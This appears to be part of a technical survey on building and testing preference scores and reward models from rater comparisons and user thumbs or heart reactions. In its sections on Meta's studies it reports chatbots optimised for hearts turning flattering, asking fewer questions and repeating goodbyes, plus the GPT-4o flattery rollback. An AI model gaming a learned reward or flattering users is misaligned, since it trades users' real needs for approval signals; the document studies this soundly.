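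*Centring* also uses references but keeps the score's units. It subtracts the average score of several reference outputs, generated for the same prompt, from each output's score. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) does something similar in training by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of each pair's scores, which pulls the pair's average towards zero. The aim was to combine several reward models, and taking the lowest or median of their scores makes no sense if each model's scores are offset by different constants.

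Centring assumes that the reference outputs are about equally good for every prompt. When they aren't, centring removes real differences in quality between prompts. *Poolwise* used six reward models to pick the best 30% of HelpSteer replies across all prompts. With raw scores, the chosen replies had an average human rating of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Centring lowered the average for every reward model, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, because it replaced good replies to prompts that most models handle well with mediocre replies to prompts they handle badly. Centring is fine for comparing versions on the same prompts, but it is a poor way to identify good replies.

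To learn the constants from people, a team can use *cross-prompt comparisons*, in which a rater sees two different questions, each with an answer, and chooses the better answer. Sun and Shen argue that the theory allows such comparisons. They prove that outputs to different prompts differ more in quality, on average, than outputs to the same prompt if the quality of each prompt's outputs follows a symmetric, single-peaked distribution. Raters should therefore make fewer mistakes when comparing across prompts. In their experiments, reward models trained on cross-prompt pairs selected better outputs, especially when the outputs to a single prompt were similar.

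However, the "rater" in those experiments was another reward model, which always produces a preference between a good poem and a good explanation of a tax form, while a person may not have one. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) says that people can compare responses to different prompts if they judge by a single value that applies to all prompts. That is plausible for two wordings of the same question, but much less so for a poem and an explanation of a tax form. A support team could ask raters which of two customers got more of the help they needed, but should check that the raters agree with one another before paying for thousands of answers.

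Ratings of single outputs also fix the constant, because a model trained to predict them has to get the level right. In *Poolwise*'s most careful experiment, one set of models learned from full ratings and another only from the differences between ratings of replies to the same prompt. Among the larger models, those trained on differences did slightly better on the usual accuracy measure, ranking 76.1% of pairs of replies to the same prompt correctly, compared with 75.3%, but the set of replies they selected across prompts was worse by 0.12 points.

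Ratings, however, are coarse. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had the same raters rate replies and then compare them. In 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, the raters consistently preferred one reply. Even so, *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) trained many models on both versions of this data and found that those trained on ratings beat the Bradley–Terry models trained on comparisons by a large margin. Wang and colleagues got their best result by training on helpfulness ratings first and comparisons afterwards. This is a sensible default for a team that can afford to collect both.

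To convert a score into a percentage of problems solved, the team still has to calibrate it against measured outcomes. That calibration averages over whatever constants remain, so it may fail when the mix of prompts changes.

### When the right order is enough

Sun and Shen argue that Bradley–Terry solves a harder problem than necessary, because it tries to get the probabilities right when picking the best of several replies takes only a correct ranking. Their simpler method ignores the pairing. It labels each output "won" or "lost", trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label from the prompt and the output, and uses the predicted log odds of winning as the score. Any standard classifier will work, including decision trees. Across more than 12,000 runs, the classifiers generally picked better outputs than Bradley–Terry models did, and their lead grew as the labels got noisier. Bradley–Terry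 did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, a level of accuracy that human raters rarely reach. Here too, a reward model supplied all the labels and the final grades, so it is unclear how far the advantage carries over to human raters.

The classifier has a serious flaw as a measurement tool. Every pair has one winner and one loser, so the labels for each prompt average one half, whether the replies were all excellent or all useless. The classifier therefore learns to score replies relative to the average for their prompt. Its scores also depend on how replies were paired, since a mediocre reply counts as a winner if it was compared with a terrible one.

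| Use of the score | What has to be right | Can same-prompt comparisons supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the best of eight replies | Order within a prompt | Yes |
| Keep the best 30% of a log | Order across prompts | No |
| Compare two versions on the same prompts | Size of the gaps within a prompt | Only as log odds of raters' choices |
| Report the share of problems solved | Level | No |

The third row is the easiest to misread. The size of a Bradley–Terry gap reflects how lopsided the vote is, not how much the difference matters. If two replies differ only by a typo, 95% of raters may choose the clean one, which gives a gap of 2.9. A reply with the right refund deadline may beat one with the wrong deadline by only 70 to 30, a gap of 0.85, because many raters don't check. A version that fixed typos but got deadlines wrong could therefore have a higher average score. A better fitting method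 won't fix this, because the comparisons don't record how much each difference matters.

### Designing the comparisons

The score can only be as good as the votes, so the design of the comparison task deserves more attention than the choice of loss function.

Ties are informative for measurement. Suppose raters choose A 30 times and B 10 times, and call the other 60 pairs ties. Discarding the ties gives A a 75% win rate and a score gap of 1.10. Counting each tie as half a win for each side, as Christiano and colleagues did, gives A a 60% win rate and a gap of 0.41. Christiano's team did discard "can't tell" answers, which seems right, since not knowing is different from judging two things equal. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that human preference datasets seldom let raters express indifference, because a tie seems to carry no useful information. Wang and colleagues left the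 option out of the HelpSteer2 comparisons to stop raters from avoiding a choice and to make them look harder for differences.

Forcing undecided raters to choose would give about the same 60% if they picked at random, but they may not. In the HelpSteer2 comparisons, raters preferred the second reply in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, and much of the difference came from replies they called only "slightly better". Stronger models may have written more of the second replies, or raters may favour what they read last. Randomising the order keeps either effect from biasing the score.

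Many teams also ask raters *how much* better the preferred output is. Wang and colleagues used three grades, from "slightly better" to "much better", and tried two ways of using them. One requires a larger gap in score for a stronger preference. The other multiplies the loss by the strength of the preference, so "much better" counts three times as much as "slightly better". On RewardBench, which measures how often a model picks the better of two replies, requiring a larger gap left the result at 91.5, while multiplying the loss raised it to 92.7.

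If 60 raters find A slightly better and 40 find B much better, training with these weights gives B the higher score, even though more raters preferred A. The team may want that result, but the difference between the scores is then no longer the log odds of a rater choosing one output over the other. Different groups of raters may also use the scale differently. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40,476 comparisons through two vendors. Raters at one vendor mostly gave clear verdicts, while those at the other mostly hedged. The vendors may have trained their raters differently, or the second vendor's prompts may have been easier. A team that combines two such sources should use only the direction of each preference, unless both vendors have graded some of the same pairs.

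With a fixed budget, a team can collect one judgment on many pairs or several judgments on fewer. Stiennon and colleagues found that the majority vote of three raters matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single rater, but they mostly collected single judgments to cover more pairs. They also found that dropping low-confidence judgments, or raters who often disagreed with others, did not improve the reward model. This makes sense because the loss already averages over noisy votes.

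However, one vote per pair hides disagreement. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked three annotators to estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each of two answers. The estimates' correlation with a popular reward model's predictions was 0.80 for prompts with a single correct answer and 0.57 for prompts with several. The test had only 150 examples, but asking for such estimates is a cheap way to find out where opinions divide. A reasonable compromise is to collect one vote per pair for most of the training data and five or more for a few hundred randomly chosen pairs.

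Agreement figures for published datasets can depend heavily on how the data were filtered. Raw agreement on the HelpSteer2 comparisons was moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.49 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Wang and colleagues then kept the three most similar judgments on each pair, discarded the 10% of pairs on which even those were far apart, and left out pairs whose judgments averaged zero, after which kappa was 0.88. This filtering may well help training, but the higher kappa is mostly a result of removing disagreement. The filtering also leaves few close calls in the dataset, whereas comparisons between successive versions of a product are largely close calls.

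Instructions to raters determine what the score measures, so they should describe the desired outcome. For a support team, "Which reply is more likely to solve this customer's problem without a second contact?" is a better question than "Which reply is better?" For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues told raters of code to check for readable comments and raters working in languages other than English to mark down replies in the wrong language. They encouraged web searches to check facts and banned AI models. Stiennon and colleagues had raters write down what they took each summary to mean before showing them the original post, which brought out ambiguities that people miss once they have read the post. They also included the same kind of comparison in most batches, so that they could detect drift in raters' standards from changes in its result.

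How the team *draws the pairs* affects both the noise and the meaning of the score. In Stiennon and colleagues' data, agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest pairs (two summaries from the same model) to about 85% for the best raters on the easiest pairs. Pairing outputs from different models, as in HelpSteer3, produces clearer votes. But very unequal pairs are little help in measuring the size of a gap, because 99 wins in 100 implies a gap of 4.6 and 100 in 100 implies an infinite one. Christiano and colleagues sent people the pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagreed most, and on some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. For a release decision, a good share of the pairs should compare the old version with the new one on recent prompts.

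*Length and format* need their own checks because both people and reward models respond to them. Stiennon and colleagues used only posts whose human-written summaries were between 24 and 48 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), but their models still learned to write longer summaries. After adjusting for length, raters preferred the models' summaries to the human references about five points less often, or around 65% of the time for the larger model. A team can pair outputs of similar length, or include the length difference as a separate term when fitting the score, then drop that term when using the score. Either way, it has to decide how much extra length is justified, since a longer summary may cover more. Formatting can also reveal which answer is correct. Wang and colleagues' HelpSteer3 paper criticises RewardBench because the right answers to its maths problems appeared in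 a box and the wrong ones after a heading, so a model could score well by picking the boxed answer.

### Scalar and generative reward models

The models described so far are *scalar* reward models, which take a prompt and an output and return a number in one step. A *generative* reward model writes a critique and then gives a verdict, usually on two outputs side by side. Writing the critique lets the model work through the problem before deciding, and the team can read it when a verdict looks odd.

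The evidence on whether scalar or generative reward models are more accurate has changed quickly. When Wang and colleagues trained both kinds on the HelpSteer2 comparisons in 2024, the best Bradley–Terry model trained from scratch scored 92.7 on RewardBench. A model that wrote a justification first scored 88.1, and 90.0 when it named the better reply without one. A year later, with the larger HelpSteer3 dataset, generative models scored higher than scalar ones trained on the same data.

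A persuasive critique is weak evidence that the verdict is sound. With only two possible verdicts, a model can be right half the time by guessing. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' critiques with human critiques of the same pairs. Among Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 26% came with a flawed critique, compared with 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small specialised model. Right answers with wrong reasoning were very uncommon on maths problems, where guessing rarely works. Another language model did the matching, and it may have marked down some critiques for raising valid points that the human critic had left out. But rewarding models for agreeing with the human critiques, as well as for correct verdicts, made their verdicts more accurate, which suggests that the mismatch was a real weakness.

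The scalar model takes less compute to score a million logged replies because it doesn't have to write a paragraph about each one. A generative model that only compares pairs doesn't produce a score for a single output, so the team has to have the model compare each reply with a reference, in both orders and preferably several times, and use the share of wins as the score. This is slow, but it removes the free constant.

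Asking a generative model to rate each output on its own, on a scale fixed in the instructions, only partly gets around the constant. *Poolwise* had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 rate the HelpSteer2 replies, and 46% and 50% of the variation in their ratings lay between prompts, compared with almost none for the human raters. The models also often gave equal ratings to replies to the same prompt. Even after averaging ten ratings per reply, one model tied on 27% of these pairs and the other on 36%.

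## Adding thumbs, stars and reactions from users

A user who clicks thumbs-up is judging a single reply, so ratings contain information about the overall quality of replies, which comparisons between replies to the same prompt lack. The user also has a real problem and may know things that aren't in the log, such as whether the suggested fix worked.

Some evidence suggests that what users know is hard to replace. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared answers that a language model had revised with and without users' remarks. The revisions that used the remarks resolved the user's error more often, but LLM judges often preferred the revisions made without them. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) predicted which answers users would reject in a language-model tool built into a hospital's health records. Adding the user's role and department and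 which language model was answering, details that hired raters often don't see, improved the usual accuracy measure by 16% over the text of the question alone.

But ratings are scarce. Only 1.6% of the hospital tool's users gave explicit feedback. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a nine-week study of a chat assistant for software developers, users rated about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%.

Ratings are also coarse. A user gives two replies of similar quality different thumbs only if the user's standard lies between them. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) analyses a model where everyone agrees on the order of the items and nobody makes mistakes, but each user has an unknown threshold for approval. In this model, a nearly perfect ranking of n items takes a number of users proportional to n², while sorting by comparisons takes about n log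 n comparisons. For 100 items, ignoring constant factors, that is 10,000 users against fewer than 700 comparisons. Thumbs are therefore a poor way to separate two similar versions. Their main attraction is that they measure the level of approval, which is also what non-response distorts most.

### Who leaves a rating

Suppose 10,000 people use a chatbot, and 8,000 are satisfied and 2,000 are not. If 1% of the satisfied users and 8% of the dissatisfied ones leave a rating, the team gets 80 thumbs up and 160 thumbs down. The dashboard shows 33% positive ratings, though 80% of users are satisfied. If the team then makes the thumbs-up button more prominent and satisfied users become twice as likely to click it, the team gets 160 of each rating. The positive share rises to 50%, though the number of satisfied users hasn't changed.

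In general,

odds of a thumbs-up among ratings = (satisfied ÷ dissatisfied) × (response rate of satisfied ÷ response rate of dissatisfied)

The first dashboard has odds of 4 × 1/8 = 0.5, and the second has odds of 4 × 2/8 = 1.

If the ratio of response rates stays constant, the team can still learn from changes in the ratings. Suppose a new version raises satisfaction from 80% to 90%. The odds of a positive rating become 9 × 1/8 = 1.125, so 53% of ratings are positive. The odds have grown by a factor of 2.25, which matches the true change in the odds of satisfaction, but the 20-point jump on the dashboard is twice the true gain. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) takes this approach to thumbs data from Anthropic's chatbot Claude. It warns against comparing the absolute rates with those in general traffic, but treats trends over time as informative. That is reasonable only if the mix of users who respond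 stays the same, and a new version can easily change it, for example by ending its replies with "Did that help?"

It helps to report thumbs up and thumbs down separately, per 1,000 conversations. When the button became more prominent, thumbs up rose from 8 to 16 per 1,000 and thumbs down stayed at 16. A real rise in satisfaction would normally have reduced thumbs down as well. But the team still can't calculate the satisfaction rate from these two counts, because it doesn't know how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond. Even if every thumb is sincere, the counts from before the change are compatible with any satisfaction rate from 0.8% to 98.4%.

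Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tried to recover the true satisfaction rate in a simulation. They took public chatbot replies that GPT-4 had graded, counted a grade of 7 or more out of 10 as a satisfied user, and simulated feedback in which dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to respond. True satisfaction was 62%, but only 26% of the simulated ratings were positive. Reweighting the ratings so that each topic counted in proportion to its traffic raised the estimate to 38%. This method was almost exact when topics differed only in overall response rates, but it can't correct for unhappy users responding more often within a topic. Reweighting by country, age or any other recorded trait has the same limitation.

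Their best method added the assumptions that about 7% of satisfied users leave a rating and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to. It estimated satisfaction at 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. Its error ranged from 4 to 13 points as they varied the strength of the bias. However, the assumed values were close to the ones that generated the data, which a real team wouldn't know. Morandi and Viswanathan say that an operator can read these values off the feedback channel, but the channel shows only the ratio of thumbs down to thumbs up. In the example above, that ratio is 2 to 1, while dissatisfied users are eight times as likely to respond. A team that assumed a factor of 2.5 would correct its 33% to 56%, still far below the true 80%.

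A more reliable approach is to choose conversations at random, ask those users for a rating and follow up with the ones who don't answer. If 60% answer and 80% of them are satisfied, the true share lies between 48% and 88%, whatever the others think. If 90% answer, the range narrows to 72% to 82%.

The wording of the question matters too. *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025) interviewed people about their chats and also asked them for a rating. Their ratings were much more lenient than their comments, and the two were only weakly correlated, though the comments were scored by software, which may explain part of the gap. Complaints can also make users seem less satisfied than they are. In a product survey analysed in *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026), many people who would recommend the product still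 left a negative comment, probably because they hoped the company would fix something. Asking "Is your problem solved?" leaves less room for lenient ratings or misleading complaints than asking for stars.

### Meta's heart reactions

The fullest public account of a score built from user reactions is Han and colleagues' study of the Meta AI chatbot. They wanted a signal that was common enough to learn from, clearly positive or negative, and associated with users coming back. To choose one, they compared new users' reactions on their first day with whether those users were active between 8 and 14 days later, controlling for factors such as the number of prompts on the first day. A 10-point increase in the rate of heart reactions was associated with 8% higher odds of returning, compared with 5% higher odds for thumbs up and 7% lower odds for thumbs down.

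This association is weak support for using hearts as a proxy for retention, because cheerful people may both give more hearts and come back more often. Ten points is also a very large increase, since users put hearts on only about 0.1% of messages. The largest gain in the later live test was 0.028 percentage points, which would raise the odds of returning by only about 0.02% even if the association were entirely causal.

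Han and colleagues labelled each message 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it hadn't. A million ordinary messages would contain only about 1,000 hearts, so they resampled the data to get 100,000 hearts in a million examples. Resampling leaves the ranking of replies largely intact but inflates the predicted probabilities. The odds of a heart are 1 to 9 in the training set and 1 to 999 in live traffic, so the model's odds are about 111 times too high. A prediction of 10% therefore corresponds to a real chance of about 0.1%. A label of 0 is also very weak evidence that a user disliked a reply, since most people who like a reply don't react to it. The score therefore depends on when people give hearts as well as on what they like. Users gave hearts mostly in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and often to say goodbye.

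The examples came from separate conversations, so no two were replies to the same prompt. To find out how much this mattered, Han and colleagues kept only one reply from each pair in a public dataset. A model trained on these single replies was about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred reply than a Bradley–Terry model trained on the pairs, and the gap shrank as the data grew. On 5,000 later conversations, the heart model scored a message with a heart higher than one without a heart 85% of the time.

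To test whether the score could predict heart reactions, Han and colleagues ran ten candidate versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts and compared each version's average score with the change in hearts in live tests. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 is a strong correlation. Meta had not directly optimised any of these versions for hearts, so the result doesn't show how well the score works for versions trained to raise it. It also covers only hearts, and Han and colleagues caution that long-term signals such as retention are much harder to predict.

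They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each using scores for helpfulness, safety and hearts. The versions differed only in the weight on the heart score. Meta assigned users to them at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on heart score | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
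| Change in live heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The heart score ranked the three versions correctly. It rose by 18% for the moderate version, which overstated the actual gain in hearts, and by 33% for the aggressive one, which was close. The moderate version's actual gain of 9.7% means about 1,097 hearts per million prompts instead of 1,000. Han and colleagues' 95% intervals are equivalent to gains of 0.7% to 18.7% for the moderate version and 18.7% to 37.4% for the aggressive one. But they calculated these intervals as if every prompt were independent, while Meta randomised users, and a user who gives one heart may well give several. The true intervals are probably wider, and the moderate version's gain may not be statistically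 significant.

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages mean little, because the helpfulness score comes from a Bradley–Terry model and its zero point is arbitrary. The gap of 0.25 between the baseline and the aggressive version is easier to interpret. If the scores are still in log odds, raters would prefer the higher-scoring of two replies with that gap about 56% of the time.

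The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Both optimised versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and said goodbye more often. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, but they didn't test this.

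They do recommend using the heart score to vet new versions, provided other checks cover helpfulness, accuracy and safety. Those checks are essential because the heart model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones and gave low scores to some justified refusals.

### Thumbs for ranking, not for training

Another group at Meta decided against training directly on such scores. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 successive versions of the model behind user-created AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They built models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, react with a heart, a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, or write feedback. The models that predicted continuing and thumbs-up were the most reliable. In a small study, these two and a reward model trained on raters' comparisons largely agreed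 on which versions were better. But the models that predicted user behavior had four biases that made them easy to exploit.

Users often delay their feedback, leaving an early clarifying question unrated and then giving a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that follows. A model trained on those thumbs learns to favour long answers over questions. A support chatbot would learn to avoid asking "Which order do you mean?", even though that may be the most useful reply in the conversation.

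Users tend to give a thumbs-up as they leave, so closing messages such as thank-yous and good-nights get credit for the whole conversation. Nie and colleagues link this to flattery in ChatGPT, the problem that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in April 2025.

The ratio of positive to negative feedback differs greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. Suppose 90% of ratings are positive for role-play and 50% for image generation. A model trained to predict thumbs can then do fairly well by recognising the type of conversation, without learning anything about the quality of replies. The average score it gives will also rise whenever role-play becomes a larger share of traffic. Ratings do set an absolute level for each kind of prompt, but that level partly reflects the rating habits of the people who write such prompts.

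A user who is already pleased with the conversation may approve of a mediocre reply. The models gave too much weight to earlier signs of satisfaction and too little to the reply they were scoring.

Nie and colleagues therefore used the signal models only to help rank candidate replies. Their system generates several replies to the same conversation, scores them, and keeps the best one as a training example if its score is high enough. The signals influence training only through the choice among these replies, and the main score still comes from the reward model trained on raters' comparisons.

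This arrangement handles some of the biases better than others. All the candidates share the same topic and earlier turns, so anything those add to the score cancels when the team compares candidates, but the preferences for long answers and warm farewells remain because they concern the reply itself. Ranking reduces the damage from these preferences by limiting how strongly the system can optimize for the score. Direct training differs only in degree, since Han and colleagues' method also picked the best of four replies, but repeated this over about 10,000 training steps.

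A failed release also contributed to the decision. On prompts from real users, a reward model scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. Version 12's win rate was only 43.7% on internal conversations, and a measure of active users' engagement fell by 2.9% in the live test. The team now aims for win rates of about 60% and treats anything above 65% as a warning. The reward model was trained on comparisons, so the episode is a reason for caution with any score, not only those based on thumbs.

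### Combining ratings with comparisons

A team that has both kinds of data can fit a single score to all of it. Comparisons keep their Bradley–Terry form, and each rating becomes a comparison between the reply and the user's own standard:

P(user u gives y a thumbs-up) = sigmoid(a × r(x, y) − b(u))

Here r(x, y) is the shared score of reply y to prompt x, and b(u) is an intercept for each user or rater, which is higher for stricter people. The number a lets ratings be more or less precise than comparisons. If a is 1 and a reply scores 1, a lenient user with b = 0 approves of it 73% of the time, while a strict user with b = 2 approves 27% of the time. For star ratings, each person has a threshold for each step on the scale. Training minimizes the sum of the losses from both kinds of data, so every comparison and rating helps determine r.

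Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, use a model of this kind, treating each rating as a comparison with an imaginary item whose score the model learns. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, do the same but use a normal distribution instead of a logistic one and a separate precision for each kind of judgment. Both use the same threshold for every rater, although intercepts for individual raters are standard in the statistics of graded tests. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) also lets a rater's severity and consistency vary from one test question to another. If ratings come from several products or scales, each source needs its own settings. *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality* (2020) used separate settings to merge comparisons with image ratings on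 scales such as 1–5 and 0–100.

The joint model can use ratings to determine the constant that comparisons leave arbitrary for each prompt. If it scored every reply about refunds 3 points too high, it would predict far more thumbs-up on those replies than users gave. This assumes that customers asking about refunds are about as strict as everyone else. If they are stricter, the model can't separate their strictness from low reply quality unless some of them also rate replies on other topics.

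Non-response has the same effect on the ratings as strictness. If dissatisfied users are eight times as likely to respond, the odds of a thumbs-up among ratings are an eighth of the true odds, which is equivalent to adding ln 8, or 2.08, to every b. The model can fit such data perfectly and rank replies correctly while its estimate of how many users are satisfied is badly wrong. Estimating an intercept for each person also requires several ratings from that person. A single thumbs-down could mean a bad reply or a strict user, so for people who rate only once, the team must use an average for their country or customer type. The method therefore works much better for hired raters and users who have left dozens of ratings than for passing visitors.

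Whether mixing comparisons and ratings saves money depends on the task. In Fageot and colleagues' simulations, mixing didn't help when comparisons and ratings cost the same, pairs were random and every item mattered equally. It helped when the aim was to score the best items accurately and the simulation used cheap ratings to decide which items to compare. When comparisons cost eight times as much as ratings and items were in known groups, a correlation weighted towards the top items rose from about 0.6 with either kind alone to over 0.9 with a mixture. Any split that gave at least 10% of the budget to each kind did about equally well. That budget would have bought 1,000 ratings for each of 100 items, whereas most chatbot replies are never rated. But developers can easily apply the same sequence to system versions, by using ratings to find the promising ones and then buying comparisons between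 them.

The second option is to train *separate models* and combine their scores using weights, as both Meta groups did in different ways. With separate scores, the team can spot and inspect a reply that scores high on hearts but low on helpfulness, which would get an unremarkable joint score. The weights are hard to choose because a heart probability and a Bradley–Terry score have different units. Han and colleagues tried several weights and inspected the results. A team with an outcome sample can instead estimate which weights best predict the outcome.

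The third option is to use *the rating as a feature in calibration*. The team takes conversations whose outcome it has checked and estimates the chance of success from the preference score and from whether the user left a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or nothing. Since "nothing" is a separate category, the team doesn't have to assume that silent users resemble those who respond. In the example with 10,000 users, 9,760 are silent, and 7,920 of those (81%) are satisfied. The team could estimate that percentage to within about four points by checking 400 random silent conversations, and it largely determines the overall satisfaction rate. A random sample of 500 conversations would contain only about 12 ratings, so the team should check extra rated conversations and weight them down to their true share. This option works only for live conversations, because no user reacts to a reply that a new version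 generates from a stored prompt.

For most products, separate models combined through calibration are the safest choice. The joint model is worth the effort when the same people rate many replies, or when the team has asked a random sample of users for ratings. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* reports good results for models trained on ratings, but these don't carry over directly to thumbs because the ratings came from annotators whose job was to rate the replies, not from users who chose to.

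### Users or trained raters

Han and colleagues argue that raters who follow guidelines apply the researchers' idea of a good answer, and that a product's users should be the judges instead. Their argument is strongest for things only the user can know, such as whether a repair worked or whether a drafted letter sounds like its sender. It is weaker for medical or legal questions, where a user may be pleased with a wrong answer and never learn that it was wrong.

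Nie and colleagues rely mainly on trained raters because user signals remained noisy even after extensive filtering. Raters can look things up, and a team using them can choose which replies to compare, discard pairs that differ too much in length or emoji, and collect judgments on replies that users ignored.

Their judgments were imprecise, however. Nie and colleagues had three raters compare the same pairs of replies for how engaging they were. When they tested a reward model against one randomly chosen rater's verdicts, training appeared to help very little, raising accuracy from 59.0% to at most 60.2%. On pairs where all three raters agreed, the same training raised accuracy from 66.8% to 71.0%. Reward models trained on earlier batches of data also scored only 50% to 55% on later batches from live chats, little better than chance.

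Nie and colleagues ultimately compared versions by user engagement rather than thumbs ratings. They gave each new version to a random group of users for a week and measured how much those users engaged with it. Seven of the eight versions released after launch improved on the one before. Random assignment avoids bias from who chooses to respond, because users who give no feedback are also counted, but higher engagement doesn't necessarily mean that users benefit more.

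A support team can divide the work in a similar way. Trained raters check whether the answer was correct, randomly chosen customers say whether their problem is solved, and volunteered thumbs help the team decide which conversations to read. The most informative conversations are probably those where the rater and the customer disagree. If a rater marks an answer correct but the customer says the problem remains, the answer may have been impossible to follow, or the rater may have missed something about the customer's situation. If the customer is happy with an answer that the rater marks wrong, the customer may have been responding to the chatbot's confident or charming tone, which a score trained on thumbs would reward.

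## Testing the score on held-out comparisons and other data sources

The basic test of a preference score is to set aside some comparisons before training, then count how often the score is higher for the output the rater chose. The result depends heavily on which comparisons the team sets aside.

Shuffling all the pairs and holding out a tenth makes the test too easy. If a rater ranked nine outputs to one prompt, about 32 of the 36 pairs go into the training set, so the reward model has probably been trained on every output in the held-out pairs. The team should hold out whole prompts instead, along with any near-duplicates. It should also hold out some raters, as Ouyang and colleagues did with InstructGPT's contractors, in case the reward model has only learned particular people's habits. And it should hold out at least one system version, by keeping every pair that contains one of that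 version's outputs out of training, because a release decision usually involves a version that didn't exist when the team trained the reward model.

Unfamiliar responses may reduce a reward model's accuracy more than unfamiliar prompts do. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a reward model on both in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. Accuracy fell in both cases, but the model was more sensitive to the change in responses.

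Running the three splits separately helps the team find the cause of a drop. A final test with new prompts, new raters and a new version together is the best guide to performance in use. With 1,000 comparisons and an accuracy of 70%, the margin of error is about ±3 points. The margin is wider if several comparisons share a prompt, and the team should then compute it by resampling whole prompts instead of single pairs.

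Accuracy treats small and large score gaps alike. Bradley–Terry scores also predict *how often* raters will choose each output, and the team can check those predictions by grouping test pairs by predicted probability. Suppose the Bradley–Terry model gives the higher-scoring output an 85% chance in one group, but raters choose it only 72% of the time. The log odds of 72% are 0.54 times the log odds of 85%, so if the other groups show the same pattern, multiplying every score gap by 0.54 corrects the model's overconfidence without changing the ranking.

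The usual summary is the *expected calibration error*, the average difference between the predicted and observed shares in each group, weighted by the group's number of pairs. A model that gives every output a 50% chance of being preferred has an error near zero if the order of the outputs is random, so the error means little without the model's accuracy.

### The disagreement ceiling

People disagree, so no score can match every vote. For each pair, let p be the share of raters who prefer the more popular output. Against the vote of one randomly chosen rater, a score that favours the popular output is right with probability p, and a score that favours the other is right with probability 1 − p. Therefore

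expected accuracy ≤ average of p over the test pairs

If a random rater sides with the majority 75% of the time, no model can predict individual votes with more than 75% accuracy, except by luck in a small test or by using information about the individual rater. An accuracy of 70% is therefore close to the maximum. If the 75% rate holds for every pair, a model with 70% accuracy must score the majority's choice higher on 90% of pairs, since 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 25% = 70%.

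The ceiling also depends on how the team makes its labels. If p is 75% for every comparison, a perfect score would match 75% of single votes, 84% of three-rater majorities and 90% of five-rater majorities. Two published accuracies are comparable only if they use the same kind of label.

A model can predict a person's choices better than another person would, so the rate at which two raters agree isn't the ceiling on its accuracy, as the figures for InstructGPT's contractors illustrated. If a share *p* of raters prefers one output in a pair, two random raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². When p is 75%, they agree only 62.5% of the time, while a model that predicts the majority's choice is right 75% of the time. More generally, if interchangeable raters agree on a share *a* of the pairs, the ceiling lies between *a* and (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), which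 presents a scorer for generated images, explains that a model trained on many people's choices can outpredict a person because it learns their average taste. Its scorer still agreed with the averaged ranking of several people less than a single person did.

To narrow the range, the team can collect five votes on each of a few hundred pairs and calculate two figures. Comparing each rater with the majority of all five overstates the ceiling, because the majority includes the rater's own vote. Comparing each rater with the other four understates it, because those four sometimes favour the output that is less popular among raters overall. If the true ceiling is 75% on every pair, the two figures are about 78% and 67%.

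### Preference Proxy Evaluations

Teams that use a reward model built by someone else usually check public benchmarks first. The best known has been *RewardBench* (2024), which covers chat, reasoning and safety. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether such benchmarks predict how good a chatbot becomes after training on the score, which is what developers care about most.

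Frick and colleagues' benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has two parts. The first contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed chatbots and choose the better answer. The votes cover 20 models and more than 121 languages. The second part tests correctness, using 2,555 prompts with checkable answers in maths, science, coding, general knowledge and instruction-following. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 32 answers from one model and marked them right or wrong. They mostly left out prompts that the model nearly always or hardly ever got right.

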